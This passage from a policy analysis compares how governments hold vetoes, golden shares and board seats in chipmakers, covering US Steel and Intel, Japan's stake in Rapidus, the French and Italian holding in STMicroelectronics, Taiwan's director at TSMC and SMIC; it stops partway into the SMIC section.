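Vetoes also have drawbacks. Lee Howard Adler, a labour professor at Cornell University quoted by Portside, called the constraints on US Steel significant and said they slowed the union negotiations. A company that might need permission to cut spending later has a reason to promise less at the start.

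### Which vetoes would suit a chip factory

Most of the US Steel vetoes would make sense at a chipmaker, but Intel has accepted almost none of them. The table below compares them with the terms of Intel's agreements with the Commerce Department.

| US Steel veto | Counterpart at a chipmaker | At Intel today |
|---|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Closing a factory or selling the foundry | No veto; warrants make some sales of the foundry business costlier |
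| Cutting or delaying investment | Postponing a factory or its equipment | None; Intel can move grant money between projects |
| Moving production abroad | Moving chipmaking or packaging overseas | No general veto; guardrail provisions limit expansion in countries of concern |
| Moving the headquarters or legal home | The same decision | None |
| Buying a competing US business | Buying another chip designer or foundry | None |
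| Departing from official trade recommendations | Ignoring advice on chip tariffs or import complaints | None |
| Taking aid from the Japanese government | Taking subsidies from a foreign government | No general veto |
| Cutting base salaries | The same decision | None |
| Changing sources of raw materials | Changing suppliers of wafers, chemicals or machines | None |
| Changing the charter | The same decision | No veto; Commerce has under a tenth of the votes and must usually support the board |

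The price floor would be hard to copy at a foundry, because customers order their own designs and no one publishes a price index for them. It could work for standard memory chips, which many buyers trade at similar prices.

A veto over closures would also protect less at a chip factory than at a steel mill. Granite City can go on processing slabs with old equipment, but a chip factory needs new machines every few years to stay at the leading edge. If Intel kept a factory open but stopped upgrading it, the government would preserve the jobs but lose the advanced production. The veto over investment cuts would therefore matter more, and it would need a detailed plan that officials and the company kept up to date.

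Intel would find a golden share harder to create than US Steel did. Nippon now owns all of US Steel's ordinary stock, so one owner could accept the restrictions. Intel has many public shareholders, who would normally have to approve a change to its charter. The government could instead ask for the same vetoes in a contract. But if Intel broke the contract, Commerce would have to go to court, because Intel's decision would not be automatically void, as it would be under US Steel's charter. Japan included a golden share in its arrangement with Rapidus while the company was still young and heavily dependent on public money.

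## Japan's investment in Rapidus

Rapidus is a foundry that aims to bring leading-edge chipmaking back to Japan. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, provided its first ¥7.3 billion in 2022. It is working with the American company IBM to develop 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced generation now in production, and plans to make them in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Japan held about half of the world chip market in the 1980s but has less than a tenth today, according to Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*.

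The Japanese government became Rapidus's largest shareholder in February 2026. It has since provided more than half of the company's share capital, but it normally casts only 11.5 percent of the votes. If Rapidus gets into serious trouble, the government can take a majority of the votes. It also has a golden share, which lets it block 13 kinds of decision.

### How the state invests

In 2025 Japan's parliament amended a 1970 law, the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing, to let the government invest in chipmaking. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) argued in its outline of the amended law that generative AI needed advanced chips and more servers. The amendment lets the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which reports to METI, buy shares in a chipmaker, give it equipment in return for shares and guarantee its debts.

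METI chooses the company through an open competition, and it selected Rapidus on 21 November 2025. Rapidus must now report regularly on its progress and needs METI's approval to change its business plan, according to METI's summary of the system.

IPA owns the shares but needs the minister's consent to vote them, use any other shareholder right or sell them, according to its operating rules, *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025).

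The state has provided most of its money as research subsidies, for which it received no shares. The table lists these subsidies separately from the state's other funding. Japan's fiscal year begins in April.

| Date | Source | Amount | Shares in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Eight companies | ¥7.3 billion | Yes |
| February 2026 | 32 companies, including the original eight | ¥167.6 billion | Yes |
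| February 2026 | IPA | ¥100 billion | Yes |
| June 2026 | IPA | ¥150 billion | Yes |
| Fiscal 2022 to 2025 | State research subsidies | Up to ¥1,722.5 billion | No |
| Fiscal 2026 | State research subsidies | Up to ¥631.5 billion | No |

Rapidus (2026) reported total capital of ¥424.95 billion after the June payment, of which IPA had supplied ¥250 billion, or 59 percent. The subsidy limits in METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) total more than nine times IPA's investment. The government plans about ¥300 billion more in subsidies for fiscal 2027, according to Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026).

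The state may eventually receive shares in return for some of this research money. The subsidies come through the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a state research agency, and have paid for equipment that Rapidus needs for mass production. In a June 2026 plan, METI proposed that NEDO give this equipment to IPA once the research ends, and that IPA then exchange it for Rapidus shares. IPA and Rapidus would each hire experts to value the equipment, and another expert would check the valuations. METI warned that chipmaking machines can quickly become obsolete even if they still work.

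Exchanging equipment for shares could greatly increase the state's holding in Rapidus. If IPA received shares at the same price as before, and private investors added nothing, equipment worth about ¥100 billion would give it two-thirds of the company. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025) that a single lithography machine at the plant can cost ¥50 billion. But Rapidus hopes to raise about ¥1 trillion from private shareholders. If it reached that target first, IPA would need to contribute roughly ¥1.75 trillion of equipment to own two-thirds.

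### Votes in normal times

METI caps IPA's share of the votes at one percentage point above the largest private shareholder's, however many shares IPA owns. To stay within the cap, IPA holds much of its stake in non-voting class shares.

Akazawa gave IPA's voting share as 11.5 percent in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). IPA's limit is one percentage point above the largest private holder's voting share, and IPA had enough shares to reach it, so that holder probably had about 10.5 percent. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reported that the June payment left the state's normal share of the votes unchanged. If a private investor built up a 20 percent voting stake, however, the limit would rise and IPA could vote 21 percent.

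With 11.5 percent of the votes, the state needs support from many other shareholders to win an ordinary vote. However, if shareholders deadlock over electing directors, issuing shares or changing the charter for a stock market listing, the state has a special right to decide the matter through IPA, after consulting Rapidus and the private investors. The right covers only these matters, but unlike a veto, it lets the state impose a decision.

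The Industrial Structure Council, which advises METI, explained in November 2025 that it feared a long dispute over directors or new shares could stop Rapidus from operating properly. It also considered whether the state should appoint a director, but postponed the decision because a state director might deter customers and investors.

### When the state can take a majority

IPA's non-voting shares can gain votes in an emergency. METI's share terms list three kinds:

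- Rapidus is likely to become insolvent or unable to pay its debts in the short to medium term, even after trying to improve its business.
- A key executive cannot work for a long period, for example because of illness or an accident.
- Rapidus falsifies its accounts, breaks the law, seriously breaches a contract or gives the government false reports.

Even then, IPA must first consult Rapidus. It can claim the extra votes only if those talks offer no concrete prospect of improvement. The council also expects IPA to discuss any rescue with private investors in good faith.

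Under METI's terms, IPA would make the initial judgment on whether an emergency exists, and it would need the minister's consent to use its rights. The terms do not require a court or an outside expert to confirm the emergency. Rapidus might challenge the decision in court, especially over vague wording such as "serious" breach. The terms do not set out how the state would give up the extra votes after the crisis.

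Jiji Press's *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026) put the state's share of votes in an emergency at up to 40 percent after the February payment and up to 60 percent after the next one. These figures roughly match IPA's share of the capital, which was 36 percent in February and 59 percent in June.

After the June payment, the state could normally replace the board in a crisis without allies, with almost 60 percent of the votes instead of around 40 percent. The new directors could then change the chief executive, spending plans or sales strategy.

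With 59 percent of the votes, IPA would still fall short of the two-thirds majority needed for major decisions such as mergers and charter changes. METI wants the state to have two-thirds in an emergency, or as close to that as its shares allow. Japan's Companies Act counts only the votes at the meeting, so IPA could reach two-thirds on its own if no more than about 88 percent of all votes were represented there. With full turnout, the private shareholders could block such a decision by voting together.

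Rapidus depends on government money, so if METI refused to continue its funding, the company could soon be at risk of insolvency. Under the insolvency condition, the state might then be able to take a majority of the votes. That would be a drastic way to gain control of a project the government badly wants to succeed, but the possibility gives executives good reason to listen to METI long before an emergency.

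### What the golden share covers

One of IPA's shares is a golden share. Under the Companies Act, a company can issue a class of share whose holder must approve certain decisions, and a decision made without that approval has no effect. METI required Rapidus to accept such a veto over specified matters.

| Decision | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Dissolving the company | None listed |
| Changing the charter | Only changes to the company's purpose, governance structure, maximum number of shares, transfer restrictions or class rights |
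| Reducing stated capital or the capital reserve | None listed |
| Appointing or removing directors | Only when one private shareholder, alone or with its joint holders, has at least 5 percent of the votes |
| Approving transfers of shares | None listed |
| Issuing shares, options or convertible bonds | Staff and director stock options are exempt within limits agreed with the state |
| Buying shares in another company | None listed |
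| Setting up a company in which Rapidus will hold shares | None listed |
| Combining existing shares into fewer shares | None listed |
| Merging, splitting or reorganizing the company, or selling all or an important part of the business | Also covers selling shares in other companies and leasing out or handing over management of the whole business |
| Disposing of assets related to core technology | Only if this could significantly affect the business |
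| Making, changing or transferring contracts related to core technology | Only if this could significantly affect the business |
| Changing which decisions must go to the board | Only for the matters above |

News reports have described the veto over directors more broadly than METI's terms do. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025) gave director appointments as an example of what the state could block, without mentioning the 5 percent condition. The council chose 5 percent because people commonly treat it as the point where a shareholder might change a company's direction. The condition probably makes no difference at present. If the largest private shareholder has about 10.5 percent of the votes, IPA can already veto directors.

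The golden share in Rapidus mostly protects the company's ownership, management and technology, while the one in US Steel covers more of the company's daily operations. METI's list does not include closing a factory, delaying investment or selling below a set price. Rapidus could shut down a production line without IPA's consent, unless it also sold important assets or part of the business. But METI has to approve changes to the company's business plan, which gives it a separate way to resist a cut in investment.

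Ordinary sales contracts are also missing from the list. The veto over technology contracts might cover a large customer's deal if Rapidus also agreed to share its manufacturing secrets. It probably would not cover a normal order, in which the customer receives design information and finished chips but not those secrets.

The council advised the government to publish criteria for using its votes and vetoes. Under IPA's operating rules, which predate that advice, the agency should respect management's judgment but also consider the goal of establishing advanced chipmaking in Japan. This guidance is so general that a potential investor would struggle to predict when the minister might refuse consent. The European Court of Justice rejected some golden shares because of the same kind of uncertainty.

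### Foreign buyers and technology leaks

The council wanted the golden share to prevent threats to economic security, including unwanted changes of ownership and leaks of technology. If a foreign company tried to buy Rapidus, IPA could use its vetoes to stop Rapidus from approving the transfer of existing shares, issuing new ones to the buyer or agreeing to a merger.

The veto over share transfers will become less useful if Rapidus lists on the stock market in about fiscal 2031, as it plans, because investors in a listed company need to trade its shares freely. A foreign buyer might then buy a large stake on the market, but IPA could block changes to the board once that stake passed 5 percent, so the buyer might be unable to install its own directors.

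METI also imposed rules on technology that do not depend on owning shares. Its selection rules define core technology as knowledge that is central to making the chips and not publicly known. Rapidus must give as few employees as possible access to this technology, try to keep those employees through better pay or positions, and get confidentiality promises from anyone who leaves. Suppliers and other business partners that have the technology must accept similar protections.

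Rapidus must also consult METI before taking certain steps that could expose the technology, including transferring patents, developing technology jointly with another company, and building or expanding a factory abroad. The duty applies if, for example, Rapidus learns of a risk of forced transfer or the other party does business under a foreign government's influence. METI can also tell the company that it needs to consult.

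Consultation alone does not give METI a veto, but the golden share can provide one in many cases. For example, Rapidus may one day manufacture in the United States, a possibility ruling-party lawmaker Daishiro Yamagiwa mentioned to Okasaka and Nussey. If it set up a subsidiary for the factory, it would need IPA's consent. It might also need consent for the contracts that let the subsidiary use Rapidus's manufacturing process.

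### Shareholders that may become customers

Rapidus's private shareholders (listed in Rapidus, 2026) include companies that could eventually buy its chips, such as the carmakers Toyota and Honda, the car-parts maker Denso, and the technology companies Sony, Fujitsu, NEC and Canon. Fujifilm and JX Advanced Metals, which supply materials to chipmakers, could sell to Rapidus, and several banks may hope to lend to it. IBM Japan is also an investor, and its parent company helps develop Rapidus's manufacturing process.

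A customer that invests in Rapidus may accept a poor financial return if it gains another source of chips. This makes customers useful early investors, since Rapidus has no mass-produced chips to sell. But they also have a conflict of interest, because as buyers they want low prices and early delivery, while shareholders who don't buy chips would usually prefer Rapidus to serve whoever pays most.

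None of these investors has enough votes to control Rapidus, and their shares do not entitle them to have their orders filled first. No other right to priority has been made public. Management might still be more receptive to requests from a large shareholder. GMT8 Press' *Japan approved an additional subsidy of 631.5 billion yen* (2026) reported that the money was meant to help Rapidus do work for Fujitsu. If so, Fujitsu benefits as a customer from state funding for a company it partly owns.

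Japan has combined state money and customers' money in a chipmaker before. Renesas, which makes many of the chips that control cars, was in financial trouble in 2012. A state-backed fund, the Innovation Network Corporation of Japan, and eight companies, including Toyota, Nissan and Canon, agreed to rescue it. In 2013 they invested ¥150 billion, of which the fund provided about ¥138 billion and took roughly 69 percent of the votes.

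The customers had a clear reason to help, since a carmaker cannot easily replace a chip it has already designed into a vehicle. Their stakes were too small to give them control over Renesas's output, but the state fund had that power in principle because it could elect the board. The fund later sold its shares in stages, finishing in 2023.

Renesas shows that the Japanese state can take open control of a chipmaker and later return it to private investors, but it is a weaker guide to whether Rapidus will succeed. Renesas already had working factories and customers who depended on them, whereas Rapidus's investors are paying for a factory before they know how well its chips will work. Private investors also have a much larger part in Rapidus, with about 41 percent of its capital.

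### Conditions on supply and customers

METI's selection rules require Rapidus to show that it has a realistic prospect of winning customers, but they don't require it to reserve chips for Japanese companies or let the ministry choose its buyers. Under the rules, production begins only when Rapidus makes chips for continuing business with customers, so making prototypes doesn't count.

Rapidus has to involve Japanese suppliers as far as possible. It also promised to look for customers in Japan, according to METI's summary of its business plan, *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*. This promise does not prevent it from selling most of its chips abroad. NEDO's research contracts, which are separate from the selection rules, may contain further conditions.

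The published terms do not let METI choose Rapidus's customers, but METI receives information that could help it influence sales. The council told the government to monitor marketing, orders, factory investment and Japanese manufacturers' use of advanced chips, and to keep track of board meetings and other important internal meetings. METI might use this information to encourage a sale to a Japanese carmaker, for example.

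Officials report the results to a METI committee at least every three months. The public sees much less, and in April 2026 the committee reviewed Rapidus's progress in private to protect commercial secrets.

### The case for limiting the state's votes

The council gave two main reasons for keeping the state's everyday voting power low. Rapidus has to make decisions quickly in a fast-changing industry, and political or diplomatic disputes could make customers and investors wary of a state-controlled company. An American chip designer, for example, might hesitate to give confidential designs to a foundry if it thought Japanese officials could use their votes to help a local rival.

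The limit also helps the government attract private money, because a bank or manufacturer has less reason to invest if one owner can overrule everyone else at shareholder meetings. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* reported that the government wants to keep the private sector in charge.

Even with the voting limit, the government can influence Rapidus through its funding. Before each new investment or guarantee, parliament must approve the money and officials must check the company's progress. METI can also ask Rapidus to change its plan. Because the company needs several hundred billion yen a year from the government, its chief executive will take such requests seriously, even if IPA casts only 11.5 percent of the votes.

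The arrangement gives private shareholders some protection. They normally elect most or all of the board, although IPA can veto their choices. METI must identify an emergency before it can use its much larger block of shares, so it cannot legally take control of Rapidus just because it dislikes a customer.

### Who bears the risk

The state has taken most of the financial risk at Rapidus. Its investment and subsidy limits total about ¥2.6 trillion, compared with about ¥175 billion from private shareholders, so it has committed roughly 94 percent of the combined amount. The private figure includes money from the Development Bank of Japan, which is affiliated with the government.

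The state and private investors paid the same price per share in the 2026 funding and should receive similar returns on those shares. But the state also paid for the research. Rapidus would have to be worth about ¥4.4 trillion for the state to recover ¥2.6 trillion by selling a 59 percent stake. Private investors could recover their money if the company were worth only about a tenth of that. The gap between these two valuations would narrow if IPA received more shares in return for the research equipment.

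A government official told Okasaka and Nussey that nobody would know for ten years whether Rapidus had succeeded and that no one would be able to take responsibility. The official pointed to losses at the Cool Japan Fund, a government-backed investor. This is a serious objection to a project in which the minister controls both the funding and the state's shareholder rights.

Akazawa says Japan needs to take part in advanced chipmaking while AI is increasing demand. The government may also value a domestic supply of chips in a crisis, even if it loses money on its shares. This argument depends on Rapidus producing good chips at a reasonable cost. A factory that needs constant subsidies and has few customers would provide much less security.

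METI has tried to limit the risk by refusing to guarantee all of Rapidus's debt, a principle it set out in July 2025. Lenders that could lose some of their own money have more reason to examine the company's plans. Rapidus still hopes to borrow more than ¥2 trillion with partial state guarantees. The council found that Rapidus would need additional public and private funding if production started late, prices fell or costs rose.

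### Production and customers in late 2026

Rapidus first demonstrated individual 2-nanometre transistors at Chitose in July 2025, but combining them into useful chips is harder. According to reports in November, the company was having trouble making working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). A foundry cannot make competitive AI chips without SRAM.

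Rapidus told EconoTimes that it still planned to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). However, Nikkei Asia reported on 3 December that the company's high-end AI chips would not reach full-scale production until fiscal 2028 or later. Standard chips would come first, according to Faisal's summary of the Nikkei report, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026).

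Rapidus had planned to win orders for AI data centres before expanding into cars and robots. Because of the delay, its first chips will instead use a design kit intended mainly for cars and robots. That might suit shareholders such as Toyota, Honda and Denso, but Rapidus will have to wait longer to supply the AI companies whose demand helped justify the project.

Rapidus has many potential customers but few firm commitments. By April 2026 it was talking to more than 60 companies and had progressed to rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). In July it still had no committed customer for large volumes (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies, including the chip-design software firm Synopsys, to help customers prepare their designs. Nori Chiou, an investment director at White Oak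 Capital, saw progress in the partnerships but did not think they proved commercial demand.

An executive at a potential customer told Okasaka and Nussey that moving all the company's orders from TSMC to Rapidus would be too risky, because the company might not be able to return to TSMC if the new chips failed. Smaller orders seem more likely at first. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought Rapidus could attract companies that TSMC does not treat as a priority.

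The state could take a majority of Rapidus's votes only if IPA showed that one of the listed emergencies, such as a likely insolvency, had occurred and that talks with the company had not produced a solution. A late start alone would not be enough, but METI could respond to one sooner by asking for a new plan or withholding further support, without using the state's shares.

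## STMicroelectronics and TSMC, where states hold board seats

Japan's advisers put off giving the state a director at Rapidus because they feared it would deter customers. France, Italy and Taiwan, by contrast, have had representatives on chipmakers' boards for decades. France and Italy jointly own more than a quarter of STMicroelectronics (ST), which sells mainly to carmakers and industrial companies. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, the foundry that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

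### The French and Italian holding

ST was formed in 1987, when the Italian chipmaker SGS Microelettronica merged with the non-military chip business of France's Thomson, according to the company's own history. It is registered in the Netherlands and, like many Dutch companies, has two boards. A managing board of two executives runs the business, and a supervisory board of nine outsiders oversees them.

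The two states own their shares through ST Holding, which Italy's economy ministry and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, own equally. STMicroelectronics' *Form 20-F*, the annual report for 2025, puts the holding at 250.7 million shares, or 27.5 percent of those issued. Because the shares ST had bought back carry no votes, the states had 28.2 percent of the votes, or about 14 percent each.

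ST Holding can usually win a shareholder vote with a block of that size. If 70 percent of the votes are cast, a resolution needs just over 35 percent of the total to pass, so ST Holding needs fewer than 7 more percentage points, or about one in six of the votes cast by other investors. STMicroelectronics therefore calls ST Holding its controlling shareholder in its annual report and warns investors that ST Holding's political interests may conflict with theirs.

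France and Italy have a shareholder agreement that divides this power equally:

- Each state may propose the same number of supervisory board members, in practice three of the nine, and ST Holding must vote for them.
- ST Holding can cast its votes only if both states agree how.
- One state proposes the chairman and the other the vice-chairman, and they swap every three years.
- Each state also proposes a financial controller to the supervisory board.
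- Neither may buy ST shares outside ST Holding, or sell its stake to one of ST's ten largest competitors except in a public offer.

Under Dutch law, a shareholder that acquires 30 percent of the votes must offer to buy the rest of the company. If ST bought back another 53 million shares, about 6 percent of those outstanding, ST Holding's share of the votes would reach 30 percent without it buying any shares. According to the annual report, this may limit how many shares ST can repurchase.

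### Seven votes out of nine

Shareholders appoint the members of both boards, but only from names the supervisory board proposes. The supervisory board needs three-quarters of its members to approve any resolution, or seven votes when all nine seats are filled.

France and Italy together have six nominees, so they need the support of at least one of the three independent members to propose a new chief executive. Any three members who vote together can block a proposal, so each state can stop an appointment if its nominees stay united, and so can the independents.

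France and Italy could take the drastic step of removing the independents. Shareholders can dismiss supervisory board members, and the board needs at least six. If the two states won a vote to remove all three independents, their own nominees would make up the whole board and could pass any resolution that five of them supported. Both governments would have to want the same outcome and be willing to alarm every other investor to get it.

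### The foundation that can dilute a hostile buyer

ST has a further defence that neither state controls. An independent Dutch foundation, Stichting Continuïteit ST, has an option to buy up to 540 million preference shares. The foundation can use the option if its own board decides that someone is acting against the interests of ST, ST's shareholders and its other stakeholders. In a takeover attempt, ST's two boards must also have declined to support the bid.

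The foundation has to pay only a quarter of the shares' face value, and the shares can stay outstanding for at most two years. If each carried one vote, the full 540 million would hold about 38 percent of all votes after the issue. That would normally be enough to hold off a hostile buyer while ST looked for an alternative. It would also cut the two states' share of the votes from 28 to about 18 percent. The foundation has never used the option.

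A government that wants to keep a chipmaker from coming under foreign control could copy this arrangement without owning any shares. But it would have to trust the foundation's board to judge when the company was in danger, since the foundation isn't accountable to any minister.

### Italy's campaign against the chief executive

Italy tested its influence over ST in 2025, after demand from carmakers and industrial customers collapsed. The company's revenue had fallen from $17.3 billion in 2023 to $13.3 billion in 2024, and its operating profit had dropped by nearly two-thirds. The Italian government blamed Jean-Marc Chéry, the French chief executive, and wanted France to help replace him.

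In April, Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said the country would act as a shareholder in "criticism and opposition" (Fonte, *Italy says it opposes the CEO of STMicro*, 2025). He also accused managers of selling shares the day before bad results came out. The supervisory board called this false (Evertiq, *STMicroelectronics responds to insider trading allegations*, 2025).

Italy had meanwhile nominated Marcello Sala to the supervisory board. Sala was a close aide to Giorgetti and ran the ministry department in charge of state-owned companies. According to *STMicro independent board members block appointment of Italy's Sala* (Loève and Vifflin, 2025), the French members supported the nomination, but the three independent members blocked it. The report gives no reason for their objection.

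The independents had the advantage in the vote count. An Italian nominee had resigned in March, leaving eight members in office, six of whom had to vote in favour for approval. With three members opposed, Sala could get no more than five votes. The vacancy also meant that Italy's two remaining nominees could no longer veto a resolution by themselves.

The agreement between the states obliged ST Holding to vote for Italy's nominee at a shareholder meeting, but it could not help Sala because his nomination never reached one. Italy asked the board to call a special meeting so that shareholders could decide, and the board refused, according to two sources cited in *STMicro rejects call to let shareholders vote on Italian board candidate* (Fonte, 2025). Sala resigned from the ministry the same day.

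Italy also could not remove Chéry. France supported him, so ST Holding could not vote against him, and Italy's nominees were far short of the six votes they needed on the board. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the supervisory board unanimously approved a plan to reorganize ST's factories while Giorgetti was attacking the managers who had drawn it up. Any Italian nominees who voted therefore supported the plan.

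### What Italy got instead

Italy did better with other candidates. In May 2025 shareholders elected Simonetta Acri, a former executive of Italy's export credit agency whom the industry ministry had backed. In October ST named two more Italians: Armando Varricchio, a veteran ambassador, and Orio Bellezza, who had worked at ST for about 40 years. Fonte (2025), in *STMicro names new Italian board members, defusing tension with Rome*, took this as a sign that Italy and France were settling their differences. Shareholders approved both in December, according to STMicroelectronics' *Resolutions approved at the Extraordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2025).

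Italy also won promises about jobs and factories, mostly outside the boardroom. At a meeting with Giorgetti and the industry minister, Adolfo Urso, ST withdrew planned job cuts at Agrate, near Milan, sources there told Il Sole 24 Ore. Fonte reported that ST had also told the government it would double production capacity at Agrate by 2027.

Italy would have had some influence in those talks even without its shares. ST employs more than 12,000 people there and expects funding from the Italian state, which can demand repayment if the company breaks the conditions. Unions also took part in the meeting over Agrate. But the government's public opposition to Chéry probably gave ST an extra reason to compromise.

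Varricchio became chairman in May 2026 and Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance, became vice-chairman, according to a statement by STMicroelectronics (2026). Dufourcq had been chairman since 2023 and the agreement required the states to swap the two posts, so the change was not a concession to Italy.

Chéry is still chief executive. In October 2026 the supervisory board asked him to stay for another year, and shareholders will vote on this at their 2027 meeting, according to a press release from STMicroelectronics (2026). If they agree, he will remain until May 2028, when he will have led the company for ten years.

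By then Italy was in a much better position to stop him than in 2025. His term was due to end in 2027, and with a full board, three united Italian nominees could have prevented the board from proposing another term. Zazoom's *STM pace armata Francia-Italia* (2026), an extract from the newspaper Il Giorno, describes the extension as a joint choice by both states.

ST's recovery may have made that choice easier. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 26 percent higher than a year earlier, and the company had returned to profit (il Giornale, *Stm, Chery resterà in sella un altro anno. Focus sui conti*, 2026). ST has not named a successor, but it has put two executives in important posts to test whether they could take over in 2028, according to La Lettre's *STMicroelectronics : comment Jean-Marc Chéry prépare le chantier de sa succession* (2026).

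Italy's half of a 28 percent holding and its third of the board seats therefore gave it strong leverage when an appointment needed renewal, because its nominees could refuse. They did not let it choose a particular director or dismiss a chief executive. As with US Steel's golden share, a power to refuse would not let a government impose new customers or products.

### Taiwan's seat at TSMC

Taiwan's state holding is much smaller. The cabinet's National Development Fund owns 1.65 billion TSMC shares, or 6.38 percent of the company, according to TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders*. The fund helped found TSMC and originally owned nearly half of it. It has been a director since December 1986 and is represented by the economist Chun-Hsien Yeh. Its current term runs until June 2027.

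The fund's own votes may not be enough to keep its seat. Taiwan's Company Act gives each share as many votes as there are seats to fill and lets the owner put them all on one candidate. With ten seats, a shareholder is certain of winning one only if it holds more than an eleventh of the shares voted. The fund's 6.38 percent stake guarantees a seat only if turnout is below about 70 percent. At higher turnout, the fund relies on other shareholders accepting a government director.

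Yeh has one vote on a board of ten. According to TSMC's annual report, the board appoints and dismisses senior officers, approves capital spending and investments, and sets dividends. Managers brief it on strategy every quarter. Yeh can therefore question a plan for a new factory abroad and vote against paying for it. If all ten directors vote, Yeh needs at least four others to defeat the plan, because a five-five split is not a majority.

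Seven of the ten directors are independent, and Taiwanese rules do not let a government representative count as one of them. That keeps Yeh off the audit and risk committee, which by law consists only of independent directors. The committee reviews legal compliance, information security and whistleblower reports, so its members would probably learn of a problem with export rules before Yeh did, though its chair regularly reports to the full board.

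### The laws that keep new processes in Taiwan

Taiwan wants TSMC to keep its newest manufacturing processes on the island, partly because this gives other countries more reason to protect Taiwan. The government pursues this goal mainly through laws that would apply equally if it sold all its shares in the company.

The tightest rules cover Taiwanese companies' investments in China, which need the economy ministry's approval under the law that governs relations with the mainland. Rules from 2015 allow chipmakers to build a few advanced factories in China, but the process must be at least one generation behind what the company uses in Taiwan. TSMC's Nanjing factory opened under those rules with 16-nanometre production, when the company already had a newer process in Taiwan.

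The Statute for Industrial Innovation requires the ministry's approval for large investments in other countries, including TSMC's factories in Arizona. Parliament strengthened the statute in April 2025, listing national security as a ground for refusal. Officials said they would use it to keep factories abroad at least a generation behind those in Taiwan.

Taiwan also controls the technology itself. The Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get permits to ship sensitive goods, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. A national security law makes it a crime to pass protected technology abroad, including methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below.

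If TSMC's managers wanted to start its next process in Arizona before Taiwan, and Yeh voted against the plan while the other nine directors voted for it, the plan would pass. The economy ministry could still block it by refusing the investment. The board seat might still give the government early warning, since Yeh could hear about the plan long before the company applied for approval.

Besides the law, TSMC has a practical reason to keep new processes in Taiwan. Its research engineers are there, and problems with a new process are easier to solve when the factory is close to the people who developed it. TSMC might have followed much the same order without any rule. The legal limits would matter most if a foreign government offered enough money, or threatened high enough tariffs, to make the company change its plans.

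### What a nominee owes the company

A state's nominees owe duties in the Netherlands and Taiwan similar to the duty of loyalty they owe under Delaware law. ST's supervisory board must act in the interests of the company and its business, and consider everyone with a stake in it, including employees. Taiwan's Company Act requires directors to be loyal and careful, and makes them liable for damage if they are not.

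If Italy wanted ST to supply an Italian carmaker first during a shortage, its nominees on ST's board could report the minister's wishes, like the Treasury's nominees in Kahan and Rock's example. They could also argue that ST would need the carmaker's business for years. But they could not properly support putting the carmaker first if they believed ST would lose better customers as a result.

Dutch law gives a nominee more scope to defend jobs because it requires the board to consider employees. An Italian member who opposed cuts at Agrate could therefore be acting in the interests of both ST and the Italian government. Such an overlap is harder to find when a government wants a company to turn away a profitable buyer.

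These duties also limit what a nominee can tell the government. Directors see confidential plans, and a director who gave a ministry individual customers' names and orders could breach their duty to the company. This would be especially sensitive at TSMC, whose customers compete with each other and trust it with their designs.

Taiwan has more control over its nominee than Italy does. Taiwan's Company Act lets the fund replace its representative at any time during the term, without a shareholder vote, so Yeh could lose the seat for ignoring instructions. At ST, Italy can only press a nominee to resign, and the supervisory board must propose any replacement for shareholders to approve. Independent members therefore have a say in whom Italy sends, as they did with Sala.

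### Customers, product features and export rules

France, Italy and Taiwan are not known to have used a board seat to choose a chipmaker's customers, change the features of its products or tighten its compliance with export rules. Board discussions are private, so a request could have gone unreported. But the dispute at ST produced months of leaks, and the reported grievances were about executives, financial results, jobs and investment.

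A chip made by TSMC reached Huawei, despite American restrictions on supplying the company, while the state had a director on TSMC's board. TechInsights, an outside research firm, found the chip in October 2024 when it took apart a Huawei AI processor. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipments to the customer that had ordered the chip. Public accounts mention no role for the state's director.

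A director would have had little chance of spotting it, because the order came through another company and boards do not normally check who is behind each chip design. To catch such a case, a government would need customer records and engineers who could recognize a suspicious design, and a vote on capital spending does not provide either.

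## SMIC and Chinese state ownership

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had begun to intervene in how Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, distributes its output, because they wanted priority for Huawei, a Chinese technology company that designs AI chips. State-owned investors hold more than a fifth of SMIC, but the officials may not have used those shares to intervene. The Journal attributed the intervention to the authorities, who have many other ways to press a Chinese company. If they did use the shares, this would probably be the clearest case of a government using ownership to choose a chipmaker's customers.

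SMIC's choice of customers has unusually large effects because a Chinese designer of advanced AI chips that loses its place there has almost no other foundry to use. American export rules stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, and SMIC is China's only foundry with a process in the 7-nanometre class, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

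### Shareholders and directors

SMIC is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Its largest shareholder is China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a state-owned telecoms company. The second largest is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which the central government set up to invest in chip companies. The table shows the state-owned holdings at the end of June 2026, from SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), and the SMIC directors linked to each investor.

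| State-owned investor | Share of SMIC | Linked directors |
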